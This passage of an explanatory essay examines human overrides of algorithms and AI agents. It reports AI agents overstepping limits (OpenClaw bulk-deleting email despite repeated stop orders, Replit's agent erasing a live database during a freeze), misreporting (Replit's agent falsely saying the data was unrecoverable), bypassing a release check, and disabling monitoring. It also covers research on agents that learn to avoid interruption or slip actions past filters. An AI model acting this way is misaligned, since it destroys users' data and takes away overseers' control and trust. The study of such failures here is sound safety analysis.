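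When people were better than the AI alone, adding AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the people, but when the AI was better alone, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 relative to the AI. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the program was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the program again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine.

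In the newer *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern across 420 papers on *generative AI*, which produces text, images or code. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI alone, however. If AI keeps improving, giving people the final say will lower the result on more tasks.

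People can also fail by not overriding. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. In experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, described in the special-issue overview, participants tended to take a fixed average of their own forecast and the program's. Someone who does this can trust the program too much when they have information it lacks, and too little when they don't. Suppose a shopkeeper always orders the midpoint of the two forecasts. A street festival that isn't in the program's data will raise demand from 100 to 200. The program forecasts 100 and the shopkeeper correctly expects 200, but orders 150. On an ordinary day, the program correctly forecasts 100, but the shopkeeper guesses 140 and orders 120.

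### Facts that nobody recorded

Meehl himself gave the classic exception. A formula that is usually right about a certain professor predicts that he will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs and would have had too few cases to learn from.

Many of the studies that favour formulas exclude "broken leg" cases by design, meaning cases where a person knows something relevant that the formula doesn't. The underwriters all read the same file, which is the right way to measure inconsistency but excludes anything one of them might have learned by phoning the client. Participants in the image-sorting experiments also have no inside information about the bird. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the tasks researchers choose may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory.

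Field trials capture the effects of unrecorded facts, but they can miss rare ones. Suppose one override in 1,000 prevents a loss of 2,000 and the rest cost 1 each. The average override then gains about 1. A trial with 500 overrides has a 61% chance of including no valuable ones, so that every override in it loses money. The same trial could just as easily miss a rare disastrous override, so this is a reason to run longer trials, not to assume that staff are right.

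There is some evidence that people use facts a system lacks. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in courts, describes a study of what distinguished the judges who did better than an algorithm. The researchers took extra details from case reports, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's advice. Adding these details made the better judges' decisions easier to predict and the worse judges' harder. With only 62 judges, this is suggestive at best, but it fits the car-parts trial, where the merchants' advantage had an identifiable source.

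In customer service, a worker may notice trouble before a program does. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report a trial from August 2024 with 647 workers at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. About half of them supervised an AI agent that answered routine enquiries, and they could take over a chat at any time. A monitoring program also called them in when the agent couldn't handle a question or when it detected that the customer was frustrated.

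The researchers compared these chats with similar ones that people had handled throughout:

| Who or what started the takeover | Change in duration | Change in customers returning with the same problem | Change in rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker | +9.5% | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| The program, for a technical problem | +19.1% | no significant change | no significant change |
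| The program, for a frustrated customer | +40.8% | +6 percentage points | −0.93 |

Workers who acted on their own judgement stepped in much earlier for frustrated customers than the program did, and they put more effort into the chat afterwards. Wang and colleagues think the timing explains most of the difference. That is reasonable, but workers chose which chats to take over and may have picked those they could still rescue. The program also did well on technical problems, so the workers' advantage was in noticing customers' moods.

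People too often think they have spotted a broken leg, a relevant fact that the algorithm doesn't take into account. The car-parts merchants had good private information about new products, but they overrode the tool on everything else too. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, telling people which inputs the algorithm used helped them judge when their own knowledge added anything. A shopkeeper who learns that the program ignores festivals has a reason to order 200 for a festival and less reason to depart from 100 on an ordinary day.

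### Overrides that answer to someone else

Staff sometimes override a program because of pressure from others. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a car-parts retailer that supplies both its own shops and independent ones. Owners of independent shops worried about cash and suspected that the stocking program was a sales ploy. When managers overrode the program, they reduced the recommended stock 7% of the time for the company's own shops and 37% of the time for independent shops, which resulted in worse stocking decisions.

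A company's own targets can also lead staff to override an algorithm. According to The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*, grocers tend to penalise staff much more for an empty shelf than for food that spoils in the back room, so staff override the program and order too much. These overrides are a predictable response to how the company judges its staff, and training staff to trust the program wouldn't change that.

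Staff who override an algorithm can also reveal a cost that its designers left out. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, a study of 19,417 combinations of product and shop at a supermarket chain, found that managers consistently moved automated orders forward, from busy days to quieter ones. This makes sense if staff would otherwise have to unload the lorry and fill the shelves while customers are queuing, even though it raises the cost of holding stock because goods sit in the shop for longer. In that case, the managers' orders reflect labour needs much more than demand, and a better demand forecast wouldn't change their behaviour.

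### What a compliance score leaves out

Many companies track how often staff follow a program's recommendations. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that Amazon warehouse managers repeatedly overrode a program for allocating workers when it clashed with their judgement. The overrides are evidence of a conflict, but counting them can't establish whether the managers or the program was right.

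The shop with the stock program has the same problem. Its staff override 20% of orders, so their compliance score is 80% whether half the overrides are right and the shop gains 0.40 per order, or one in ten is right and the shop loses 0.08 per order. More compliance data cannot distinguish the two cases, because the score measures only whether staff agreed with the program.

Recording results helps a company judge overrides, but often it isn't enough. Once the sales figures arrive, the company can see whether the program's forecast or the person's was closer. For most other decisions, it sees only the outcome of the option someone chose. If a merchant keeps a part on the shelf and it sells twice, the company still doesn't know what would have sold in its place. Zalando and the car-parts retailer could tell good overrides from bad ones only because they blocked some at random and compared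 profits.

A company that rewards compliance without checking how often overrides are right doesn't know whether the reward will help or hurt it. Suppose a shop pays a bonus that raises the compliance score from 80% to 95%, and staff give up good and bad overrides in equal proportion. If half the overrides were right, the shop's gain from overrides falls from 0.40 per order to 0.10. If one in ten was right, its loss shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02. The dashboard shows the same improvement in both cases. In practice, staff may not give them up evenly, because an employee who has to justify each override from the recorded data will find it hardest to defend the ones based on unrecorded facts.

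A person who accepts everything gets full marks, so the score also rewards automation bias and can stop the program from improving. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) points out that managers' overrides change the sales data from which a pricing program later learns. If nobody tries a price the program wouldn't have chosen, it gets no evidence about that price, the same problem the kitchen robot had once it stopped asking.

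In some warehouses, managers manually correct the performance scores that algorithms give workers. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of such workers, calls these managers "context probers" because they find out the reason for a discrepancy in a worker's figures. This recovers some of the information that the metric lost, but it also makes a worker's treatment depend on the manager. The study describes managers as the only source of unpredictability that workers face.

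## Software agents and the people who interrupt them

When a merchant overrides a number in a stock program, the program has to use the new one. But people steer a software agent mostly with sentences, such as "don't delete anything yet". Whether such an instruction works depends on how a language model interprets it and whether the model can still read it when the agent is about to delete something.

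### How an agent works through a long task

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on an office's shared drive, but to check before deleting anything. The agent's language model reads the request and writes a plan, then a *tool call*, such as a command to list the largest files. An ordinary program runs the command and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes the next tool call, and the process repeats until the model judges the task finished.

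This growing text is the agent's only memory of the task, apart from any notes it saves in files. A model can read only as much text at once as fits in its *context window*. When the text gets too long, many agents replace the older parts with a summary, a process called *compaction*.

A person can step in at several points. The agent's software can hold a command until the person approves it, and ordinary code enforces the hold. The person can also send a correction while the agent is working, such as "leave the legal folder alone", or tell it to stop. A message typed into the chat is often just more text for the model to take into account, and it doesn't physically stop anything as the 737 MAX's cutout switches do.

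### An instruction lost from memory

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on making AI systems follow their users' intentions, gave OpenClaw, an agent running on her home computer, access to her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This approach had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process.

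The agent began running commands to delete email in bulk. Yue's screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* gives the same explanation, that the summary left out Yue's demand for approval. Her order lapsed much as the police officer's did when something blocked the car's view. Long tasks make this more likely. If each summary keeps a given instruction with probability 0.95, it survives ten summaries with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. The test inbox couldn't have revealed the fault because it was too small to need a summary. Boeing's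 simulator test similarly left out the alarms that confused real crews.

Compaction doesn't readily explain why the later messages failed, since they had only just arrived. OpenClaw may have held them back until the agent finished a batch of commands, or the model may have read them and carried on. The screenshot fits either explanation. If OpenClaw held them back, the fault lies in how the software delivers messages, and even a model that obeyed every order it read would have kept deleting.

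### The Replit freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", erasing data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. He had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive apologised.

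The freeze was meant to prevent any change to the live system, but the agent could still change the database, so the freeze evidently depended at least in part on the agent obeying it.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit did recover the data. The false answer could have done as much harm as the deletion, because Lemkin seems to have believed it, and someone who thinks a loss is permanent may not try to undo it.

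Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that when Lemkin pressed the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain an accident will produce a plausible explanation, and people who have just caused accidents often write that they panicked.

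### Permission that stretches

In other cases the agent still has the instruction but interprets it too broadly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from a log of misbehaviour by the company's agents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

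An agent can also treat a safeguard as an obstacle. In another of these examples, a command to release new software failed a preliminary check, so the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. A check that a colleague added for good reason can look much like a temporary network fault to an agent, since both produce an error message. The lane-keeping assistant had the same trouble with gusts and cyclists. Trying another route is the right response to a network fault, and doing so is much of what makes an agent useful.

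According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed incidents in October 2026 in which agents took routine instructions as wider permission than anyone had given. The company tentatively called this "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

A tendency to press on without checking back can be serious enough to stop a model's release. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had shown high levels of deception and was also willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. These findings come from internal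 tests, so they don't show how often agents behave this way at work.

### Memory, wording or training?

If poor memory causes these failures, they should cluster in long tasks, and repeating the instruction should help. If the instruction was unclear, a human colleague would also have been unsure what it meant. If training has taught agents to persist, they can fail to follow even a clear, recent instruction, particularly when obeying it would leave the task unfinished.

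Each explanation fits at least one case. Yue's original instruction was clear, and memory loss explains why the agent didn't follow it. "Clean up old branches" was vague, although the agent could have asked which ones. "STOP OPENCLAW" was unambiguous, so if the model received it, over-persistence is the most likely explanation. Lemkin's freeze was also clear, but he had been working with the agent for nine days, so memory loss is possible.

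Some arithmetic shows how training could produce persistence. Suppose a developer scores an agent 1 for a finished task and 0 for an unfinished one. An agent that always presses on finishes 90% of its tasks, but breaks one of the person's instructions in 10% of them. An agent that asks when in doubt breaks none, but finishes only 85% because some answers come too late. Training on these scores favours pressing on. Now suppose the scoring program also deducts 1 for each breach it notices, and that it notices a share d of them. The agent that presses on then averages

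0.90 − 0.10 × d

which is below 0.85 only if d is more than one half. A scoring program that misses most breaches therefore still rewards the agent for them, even though the developer has set a penalty.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio making a similar point about cheating. When the scoring program doesn't detect a cheat, he says, "it pays out anyway", which makes the cheat more likely next time. This mechanism is plausible, but it is an inference from how training works, and the Replit and OpenClaw incidents don't show what training had rewarded.

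There is better evidence that interpreting permission is hard in itself. Anthropic built a *classifier*, a separate program that checks an agent's riskier commands before they run and blocks those it judges dangerous. In a test on 52 real agent commands that went beyond what the user wanted, the classifier let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that the company examined, it detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as consent to overwrite the shared record of earlier versions. The classifier has no task to finish, so persistence can't explain these mistakes.

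### How often agents ask and people interrupt

The most complete measurements come from Anthropic's study of Claude Code, its agent for programmers. A *turn* runs from a person's message until the agent next stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

In a sample of 500,000 sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The researchers had Claude sort the reasons for stopping, and these were the most common:

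| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
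| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Context, corrections and new requirements make up 37% of the interruptions. If Claude sorted them correctly, at least that share gave the agent information about what to do. An agent that treated interruptions as noise would lose that information.

The number of questions Claude asks doesn't show whether it asks them at the right moments. Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong points or ask unnecessary questions. Among nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The study doesn't report how often an agent asked before taking such an action, the figure most relevant to a case like Yue's. It does report that a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all the actions.

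People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Newer users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder is more skeptical and says that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

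The increase may be smaller than it looks. People who have turned off approval requests can no longer reject a command when the agent proposes it, so they may be interrupting in some cases where they would otherwise have rejected a command. Turns without approval stops are probably also longer, which leaves more time to interrupt them. On the other hand, people have less reason to interrupt an agent that works well. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

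### When people stop reading the requests

Requiring an agent to ask before every action is less safe than it seems, because people who face a stream of requests stop reading them closely, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a person would see about 124 less important requests for each irreversible one. A person who approves everything gives the agent no information, as in the off-switch game, so the request only delays the action.

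Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A careful reader would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether users were being careless, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a study environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

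The testers rejected dangerous commands 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People caught a smaller share of problems as they handled more requests, about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more. This looks like automation bias growing with repetition. But unless the researchers randomized when the problems appeared, part of the drop could arise because people who click quickly get through more requests and so are overrepresented late in a session.

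The study probably understates how many dangerous commands a careful user would catch. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and people make more mistakes when little depends on the answer. Someone working on their own project would also know which files matter. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the product and was about to make the classifier the default. But even if real users caught three times as many as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

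Evidence from real use also suggests that the classifier prevents more harmful actions than manual approval does. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

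Constant permission requests also drive people to switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for the most powerful kind of command. Without an automated check, these people's commands would realistically run with no check at all.

Simon Willison, the programmer who posted Yue's account, agrees that a classifier is better than constant requests, but notes that it would have let through the other 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic accepts that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backward for someone who reads every request carefully, and advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

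Fatigue seems to depend on what the agent asks. Anthropic reports that users who approve 97% of individual commands reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Some of those plans were presumably poor, and a rejection may only mean that the person wanted a different approach. But a plan raises questions that the person can often answer better than the agent, such as whether anyone still needs the old files. Requests to run routine commands seldom raise such questions.

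## Design measures that leave room for human judgement

A machine can ask for approval so that people can correct it, but they soon stop reading the requests. Designers can also change what a machine learns when someone stops it, how long an order lasts, how much the machine is allowed to do, and how many people are free to help it. These measures address different faults, and some interfere with each other.

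### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

A program that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid the people who interrupt it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is more important. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it gets no reward. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average. Because the objective unintentionally penalises human intervention, the robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days.

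*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test world where the agent has a stronger incentive to avoid interruption. The agent must walk down a corridor where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the game ends. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. The agent gets 50 points for reaching its goal and loses one for every step, so the highest-scoring plan is to take the detour and press the button.

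Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, however often people interrupt it, it ends up choosing what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They achieve this partly by having the button replace the robot's chosen action with another, such as "stop", which the learning program records as the action the robot took. The robot earns a reward of 1 whenever it carries a box, so the estimated value of carrying one stays at 1 despite the interruptions.

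The learning rule matters too. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of how much each action is worth in each situation. After every step they move the latest estimate toward

reward + γ × value of the next situation

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The methods differ in how they value the next situation. Q-learning uses the best action available there, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually took. Leaving γ out, the robot values being outside like this:

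| Learning rule | Value of being outside | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1, the value of carrying a box | Goes out |
| Sarsa | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | Stays in and sorts |
| Safe Sarsa | 1, the value of the action it would have chosen | Goes out |

Safe Sarsa is Orseau and Armstrong's modification of the Sarsa learning algorithm. When a person interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the person imposed.

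The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if people always stop it in the same place. So the button must sometimes fail, though less and less often. In the simplest version of one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the button works with probability 1 − 1/log t after t steps, so it would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller constant in the schedule lowers the failure rate, but a button that fails by design is no use as an emergency stop.

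*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses how other learning methods respond to overrides. Methods that keep whichever version of a program scores best have an incentive to avoid overrides in any way that works, including by making the program look acceptable to its overseer. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to get dangerous actions past the filter meant to block them. Leike and colleagues say that policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, aren't safely interruptible as they stand, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to most software agents.

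Even where the method works, it works by ignoring what the person did. The robot keeps going out in the rain and someone keeps having to fetch it, so it averages 0.5 per task, which is worse than the robot that stayed indoors. If it could see the rain and its designers had told it what rain does to robots, it would carry boxes on dry days and sort them on wet ones, and average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which accepts interruptions because they are informative, this one accepts them because it learns nothing from them. The method removes the penalty for intervention but adds nothing to the model about people's reasons for intervening.

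Orseau and Armstrong can defend this because they assume that the designers have already given the robot the right objective, so it has little to learn about its goal from an interruption. I doubt many people reaching for a stop button feel sure that the objective is right.

Ignoring interruptions causes other problems. Langlois and Everitt point out that such agents also fail to notice and avoid damage to themselves, since a broken motor changes their actions much as an overseer does. If someone shuts the robot down at 2am every night, it should plan for that and put down its boxes first, and Orseau and Armstrong say such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) takes the idea of ignoring interruptions further by proposing to move an interrupted agent into a simulation where it keeps collecting rewards, so that it never finds out anyone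 stopped it.

### Orders that last, and whose orders count

An autonomous system can lose track of an order when a bus blocks its view of the police officer who gave it, or when a summary leaves the order out. Designers can guard against this by storing the order somewhere that doesn't depend on what the system sees or remembers. When a person says "don't delete anything yet", the software can record who said it, what it forbids and what will end it, and ordinary code can check that record before each deletion. This check could have stopped Summer Yue's agent from deleting her emails even after it lost her instruction.

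The evidence for persistent orders comes mostly from failures they would have prevented. The 737 MAX redesign comes closest to a deployed example, since the software can no longer repeat a command that a pilot has reversed. Nobody seems to have run a trial comparing machines with and without persistent orders.

An order can stay in force after the reason for it has gone. For example, someone might freeze a database on Friday and leave for a two-week holiday, and on Monday nobody else knows whether the freeze still applies. Every order therefore needs a way to end, such as a date, an event, or a second person with the authority to lift it.

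A false order also does more damage if it stays in force, so the machine needs a rule for whose orders count. Orseau and Armstrong's agent responds only to commands in the form its designers specified, such as a digitally signed message. That suits a warehouse, but a police officer at a junction has no digital signature, and a reflective vest doesn't prove authority because anyone can buy one.

It helps to treat "stop" and "go" differently. Suppose that obeying a false order to stop costs 1, for the delay, and ignoring a real one costs 1,000, because the car might hit someone. If p is the probability that the order is real, the car should stop when

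1,000 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means whenever p is above about 0.1%. For an order to drive through a red light, the costs are the other way round, and the car should obey only if it is more than 99.9% sure. So a car could stop for almost anybody and still demand good evidence before breaking a rule. But false stops aren't always cheap. A car that stops for anybody will also stop for a robber, and a few pranksters could hold up a fleet. Remote staff could release a car in such cases, if they are free to answer.

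The orders that keep driverless cars out of emergency zones in California come from a known sender, cover a defined area, and stay in force when a passing bus blocks a car's view.

### Limits on what the machine can do

If designers can't trust a machine to know when to defer, they can limit what it can do. An agent without the password to the live database can't erase it, however it interprets the word "freeze". The cap on how far the 737 MAX's software can move the trim works the same way. Such limits reduce the harm from faults in a machine's model, objective or memory for corrections, including faults nobody has found yet, but they don't fix the faults themselves.

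Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four arrangements for infrastructure such as power and water:

- The machine acts alone, within preset safety limits.
- The machine acts, and a person watches and can take over.
- The machine has to wait for a person's approval.
- People set the goals and limits, and the machine works inside them.

One system may need several of these forms of human oversight at once, or need to switch between them. For example, restoring a failed service requires a person's approval, while routine maintenance only requires someone to watch. This is a proposal with no reported trial. It draws partly on two recent technical documents from international standards bodies. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers the use of conventional safety equipment around a machine that AI controls, and ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers whether people can observe an AI system, take control from it and verify that they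 can do so.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that older safety rules rely on a human operator to keep a machine within its limits, as when a pilot avoids extreme weather. A driverless car has to recognise its own limits and do something safe when fog or a burst water main suddenly puts it outside them. Stopping may be the wrong response. Some of the driverless taxis that interfered with San Francisco's emergency services had stopped because stopping seemed safe. The services reported at least 55 cases of interference, and the fire department's count later reached 74, though no case definitively harmed anyone.

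### Overrides as data

Safe interruptibility does not help the machine learn why people intervene, so someone has to collect the reasons another way. A useful record includes what the machine proposed, what the person did instead, why, and how it turned out. Designers can then add whatever the model was missing. The warehouse's records would show that nearly every shutdown happened in the rain, and an engineer could give the robot a rain sensor and an incentive to use it.

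The records of overrides have to reach the designers, and shouldn't simply go into the robot's score. If training penalizes each override, the robot will again learn that being near people lowers its score.

This measure addresses the missing model and, if designers act on what they read, also stops corrections from lapsing. The best evidence for it is the Alibaba trial, although that program used the packers' corrections but not their reasons for making them.

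Asking staff to explain every override takes time. If a shop's staff override 200 orders a day and each explanation takes 15 seconds, they spend 50 minutes a day typing. Asking about a random tenth of overrides would reduce that to five minutes. People also give whatever reason is easiest to defend, particularly if their manager reads it, so a company that wants honest records shouldn't use those records to rank its staff.

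Recording when operators accept a program's advice is also worthwhile. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest watching for unusual patterns in what operators accept. An operator who can't understand the advice may start ignoring all of it or following all of it, and a list of overrides would reveal only the first problem.

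### Testing with people who do unexpected things

Larwood and colleagues want designers to look for these failures before building anything. Designers would draw a diagram of who does what, mark each point where information passes between person and machine, ask how that exchange could go wrong, and trace the consequences. The researchers try this method on an imaginary program that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. The example comes from a real incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. The diagram shows that the program could make such a situation worse if its recommendations kept changing or took too long to understand.

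This is inexpensive and probably worth doing everywhere, but it finds only the failures the analysts can imagine. To find the rest, designers need tests in which people do things the software team didn't expect. A driverless car company could hire retired traffic officers, give them a problem such as a burst main, and let them direct traffic however they like. The engineers shouldn't know in advance what the officers will do. Boeing's simulator test shows why tests should include the confusing parts, and the Overcooked agents show why a machine should also practise with partners who don't share its habits.

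Such tests can reveal any of the faults, but a convincing result takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a car obeys hand signals at least 99% of the time, a company needs 299 trials in a row without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The trials also have to be independent, so 60 signals from each of five officers don't count as 300 trials if the car's mistakes depend on how a particular officer waves. Once the engineers have seen an improvised event, they will design for it, so the next test needs a new one.

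### Enough people to answer

A machine that correctly defers to people still needs someone available to respond. In the invented blackout example, ten staff could keep up with nine requests a minute, but requests bunch together by chance. If they arrive at random and take an average of one minute each to handle, a standard queueing formula gives a mean wait of 40 seconds with ten staff, about 5 seconds with 12, and half a second with 15. A little spare capacity therefore shortens waits considerably on ordinary days, but it leaves some staff with nothing to do.

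Adding staff makes much less difference on the worst days. If 1,000 cars ask for help at the same moment, ten people need 100 minutes to answer them and 15 people still need over an hour. No company will keep hundreds of staff idle for that. It can instead have staff start with the cars that are blocking others, or let one answer cover every car with the same question. Waymo took a similar approach when it decided to tell its cars about power cuts. But if a group answer is wrong, it misleads every car at once.

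Remote staff can't help if the connection fails. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding of driverless taxis on one street. One report attributed it to a concert elsewhere, where the audience had overloaded the phone network.

Spare capacity ensures that people's corrections arrive in time to have an effect. It can't improve the corrections, and Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a constant stream of alerts can overwhelm the people meant to respond.

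### Deliberate pauses

Convenience can be a fault if it lets people approve things without thinking. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) sorts useful obstacles by purpose. Some, such as a prompt to read an article before sharing it, restrain an impulse. Others break up automatic behaviour, get people to act, or slow them down enough to notice alternatives. The paper doesn't test this classification.

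In 2021 the computer scientists Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported an experiment in which 199 people made decisions with advice from an AI program. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy thinking hard.

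A permission request also makes people pause, but Anthropic's testers let through most of the dangerous commands they saw. The pause seems to matter less than what the person has to do during it. People can click "approve" without thinking, but making their own decision first takes some thought.

Pauses give people a chance to supply reasons missing from a machine's model before it acts. The total delay depends on how often the pauses occur. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, a 30-second pause before every action adds about an hour for each irreversible one. Pausing only before irreversible actions adds 30 seconds for each, but the software has to identify them first. Some situations leave no time for a pause, such as when a self-driving car is in the path of an ambulance.

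### Different controllers

When every machine runs the same software, one missing fact can stop all of them. Using two kinds of controller limits the damage, but less so when both tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose each kind fails in 2% of situations and one can take over from the other. If their failures are unrelated, both fail in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of situations. If half of the situations where one fails also cause the other to fail, both fail in 1%, or 25 times as often.

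The second figure is probably closer to the truth. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent, because people find the same parts of a problem hard. The commercial cruise controls that all amplified slow fluctuations are another example of a shared fault.

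Design diversity doesn't make any single machine better at understanding people. It also doubles the testing and leaves police officers to deal with two kinds of car that respond differently to the same wave. A conventional safety device around an AI controller may be a better use of the money, because it works on a different principle and is less likely to make the same mistakes.

### What the law requires

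The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires companies to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that keep road traffic and public utilities safe, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar control. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

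Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the moment of intervention well but covers little of what happens next. It doesn't require a system to remember an override or learn from it, so software that repeated its command five seconds after a person reversed it could arguably meet the wording about reversal. Ideally, a court would read "effectively overseen" more strictly.

The article doesn't apply yet. Most of the duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them:

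| What the duty covers | When it applies |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other existing systems | Only after a significant change in design |

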